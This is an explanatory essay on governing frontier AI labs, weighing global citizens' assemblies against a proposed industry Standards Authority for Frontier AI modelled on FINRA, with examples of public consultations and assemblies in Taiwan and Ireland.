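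Reassurance can therefore make a large difference in a stag hunt, but it doesn't help if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice even if the rival is certain to slow down, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty for racing could still help, but in this example it would have to reduce the company's payoff from racing by more than 2 points to make slowing down better whatever the rival did.

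Which game the companies are playing depends on their beliefs about AI. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead, since racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, similarly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both governments. But restraint would not seem rational to a government that doubted the danger and expected the winner to gain lasting military superiority.

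### A citizens' assembly as the witness

Landemore and Tang think reassurance requires both a way to check what each developer is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the checking. But the labs bring in these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they use, so a rival company has little reason to trust their reports, and a rival government has even less.

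Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is harsher about the evaluators. Amodei had compared monitoring by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Of the two games, Karpf is assuming the prisoner's dilemma.

Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. Its members would be chosen by lot, so most would have no stake in an AI company and would not be seeking election. Chinese officials might accept their word more readily than an American regulator's.

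Independence would be hard to achieve. If a worldwide lottery drew 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 170 would be Chinese and about 40 American. The Chinese government could decide whether its citizens took part, and might punish them for what they said. American politicians would probably object if an assembly that was 96% foreign set limits for American companies. Giving each region equal seats would change these proportions but bring back the unequal weights of ICANN's 2000 election.

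One small precedent is the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis, timed for the UN climate summit in Glasgow. A group of organizations used a lottery to recruit its 100 members from around the world. The assembly produced a declaration, but governments at the summit had no obligation to act on it.

The assembly's members could not test a model themselves, so they would depend on the evaluators. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a sensible division of work in which assemblies judge what a society values and how much risk it will bear. Assemblies are well suited to that job, which benefits from slow work and doesn't ordinarily require them to diagnose an urgent technical problem. To be credible, the evaluators would have to report to the assembly and get their money from someone other than the labs.

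### What would make its decisions bind

Under the stag-hunt argument, an assembly's decisions would depend on trust instead of force, so they would hold only as long as each side expected the others to follow them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore was more specific in August 2026 about how binding a related idea, a global constitution for AI, would be. She compared it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. Countries and companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research, favorable supplies of computer chips and diplomatic credibility.

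Landemore concedes that many signatories violate the Declaration daily. Another weakness is that an assembly has no chips or research to withhold. Chipmakers, AI companies and a few governments would have to impose those penalties, and they are the organizations the assembly is supposed to restrain.

Her August plan also depended on the companies for its first stage. They would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and to draft a text within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions. National assemblies would lead to a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore chose the chatbots for their speed and reach, since ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February. She acknowledges that they are not neutral, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that found the values of 25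 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. She wants the United Nations to convene the last stage so that the companies do not own the result.

The nonprofit One Project has proposed a Global AI Assembly. The group's *How to Make AI* argues that AI now serves whoever pays for it and that the public should set the rules for AI. It cites railroads, telecommunications, broadcasting and the internet as cases where, in its view, industry captured the governance of a public or common resource.

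In 1887 the US Congress created a commission to regulate the railroads, and critics later accused it of protecting them from competition. That criticism supports One Project's distrust of ordinary regulators, whom an industry can spend years trying to win over, and is a reason to prefer people chosen by lot. But the commission could at least take a railroad to court. Companies could more easily ignore an assembly that lacked a similar power, though it would be harder to capture.

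### What companies did when they asked the public

AI companies have already consulted the public several times. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the method in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants used an online tool to vote on short statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but did not discuss the issues with one another.

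The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version emphasized balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. The researchers trained one model on each version. Both models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test.

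Nothing bound Anthropic to use the results. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote it with help from outside experts and the model itself, but without public input. The participants could not have objected, because their role had ended with the exercise.

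Other companies kept the final decision too. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of getting public input, and *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* quotes its statement that the experiments were not, "at least for now", intended to be binding. Landemore, who advised that program, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. Meta went further on deliberation. In 2022 it worked with Stanford University to hold small-group online discussions about harassment in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. It held two more forums, on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people.

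These exercises show that companies can quickly consult thousands of people across many countries. But the company chose the subject each time and could end the consultations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out "democracy levels" for evaluating such efforts, which could help outsiders compare them.

### Assemblies that changed the law

Assemblies have had more effect when a legislature was ready to act. In 2024, while Tang was digital minister, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used AI to impersonate people. It then selected a group of 447 people representative of the population. Tang says they deliberated at tables of ten, and each person had to convince the other nine before an idea could advance.

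An AI system combined the proposals from 44 groups. According to Tang, 85% of the members agreed with the result and the others said they could live with it. Parties across the legislature supported the proposals, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Tang is not a neutral source, and part of the fall may have had other causes. But the case shows how an assembly's proposals can gain legal force, because Taiwan's legislature could impose duties on platforms that would otherwise have been free to ignore the 447 citizens.

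Ireland used a similar route for abortion, a more divisive question. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitution to allow it, parliament called a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to put forward the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

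A global assembly has no world legislature to play this part. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance. A formal role there would give an assembly official standing and an audience of governments. Making its recommendations binding would still require national laws, starting in the countries where the developers are based.

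### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. All three wanted outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance, but they disagreed about how much power the US government should have. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

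Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. The group was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and as of late September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The fullest account of its planned work is Li Jia's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and specify how companies should carry out promises they had already made. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members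 of the group doubted that the center had enough resources.

The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included:

- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser
- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, the head of METR
- Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation

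Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates. Barnes and Christiano, two possible scientific advisers, have obvious expertise, but both would need to deal with conflicts of interest. Barnes's organization evaluates models and might want the new body's certification, and Christiano helps govern one of the companies that body would oversee.

Membership was also unsettled. The body would decide which models were capable enough to need evaluation. The working group did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round, though they might come under the standards later. Members will worry about losing ground to any powerful competitors that stay out. But if the standards apply to everyone, the three founders could write tests that they can easily afford and smaller developers cannot. Li reports that some people in the industry feared a new barrier to entry, particularly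 for open-source developers.

The companies first wanted federal involvement. According to Li, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the body's enforcement powers remained undefined and that Bill Gates had said self-regulation was not enough for AI.

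### What government oversight adds at FINRA

The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which fund it through fees. Its board normally has 22 governors, of whom 11 represent the public, 10 come from the industry, and one is FINRA's chief executive. Firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small, medium-sized and large firms. Investors, whom FINRA exists to protect, do not elect any governors, and the board itself fills the public seats with people who have no significant business ties to brokerage firms.

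FINRA's authority comes largely from a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and can rewrite the rules itself. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court ruled at a preliminary stage that FINRA could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

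| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public | Undecided |
| Who approves its rules | The SEC, in most cases | No government body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Undefined |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Undefined |
| Public seats on its board | A majority of one over industry | Undefined |

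Without a similar law, a developer that the Standards Authority expelled could keep selling its models. The founders could sign contracts that fined members for breaking the rules, but these would bind only the companies that chose to sign. An agreement among rivals to delay products might also violate competition law, even if they had good reasons. Government supervision gives FINRA's rules considerable protection from such claims.

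Government oversight doesn't guarantee good results, as Bernard Madoff's fraud showed. Madoff ran a brokerage firm supervised by both FINRA and the SEC, and had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Both regulators examined the firm and missed the fraud, which came to light in 2008 only after Madoff confessed to family members.

### Choosing between them

Austin proposes that any new structure must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. A well-run assembly would do best on representation, while an industry body with real penalties could do more to hold its members to account. The Standards Authority would answer mainly to the companies that set it up. If the three founders shared its costs equally, each would provide a third of its income. Unlike Verisign at ICANN, any of them could stop paying and leave.

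Supporters of the industry body can reasonably reply that its staff would understand the models and that it could start work within months, while Congress and the White House were still arguing. They can also point to FINRA, which fines and expels firms even though industry funds it. Several of the candidate leaders have served in government under presidents of both parties, and they might refuse to lead a sham. These are good reasons to begin with an industry body, but FINRA's example supports putting a government agency above it soon afterwards.

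Supporters of an assembly would say that technical knowledge cannot settle how much danger is acceptable. Austin quotes Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. That is a judgment about other people's lives, and a software engineer is no better qualified to make it than a nurse or a farmer. Supporters can answer the objection about legal force by pointing to Ireland and Taiwan, where elected politicians acted on what assembly members recommended. But both of those assemblies had a government behind them from the start, while Landemore and Tang's is supposed to be independent of governments.

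The two designs could work together because each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose a national citizens' assembly decided that companies should not release any model that would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, even if this delayed useful medical products. The standards body could turn that decision into tests and update them every few months. A law could require developers to pass the tests and let a government agency review the results. The standards body's experts would still have a lot of power, since their choice of tests might decide which models passed.

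The assembly could keep some control over the experts by choosing the public members of the standards body's board. A board drawn by lot would be too small to mirror the population, but a large assembly could interview candidates, hear from the chosen members every year and replace those who had grown too close to the companies.
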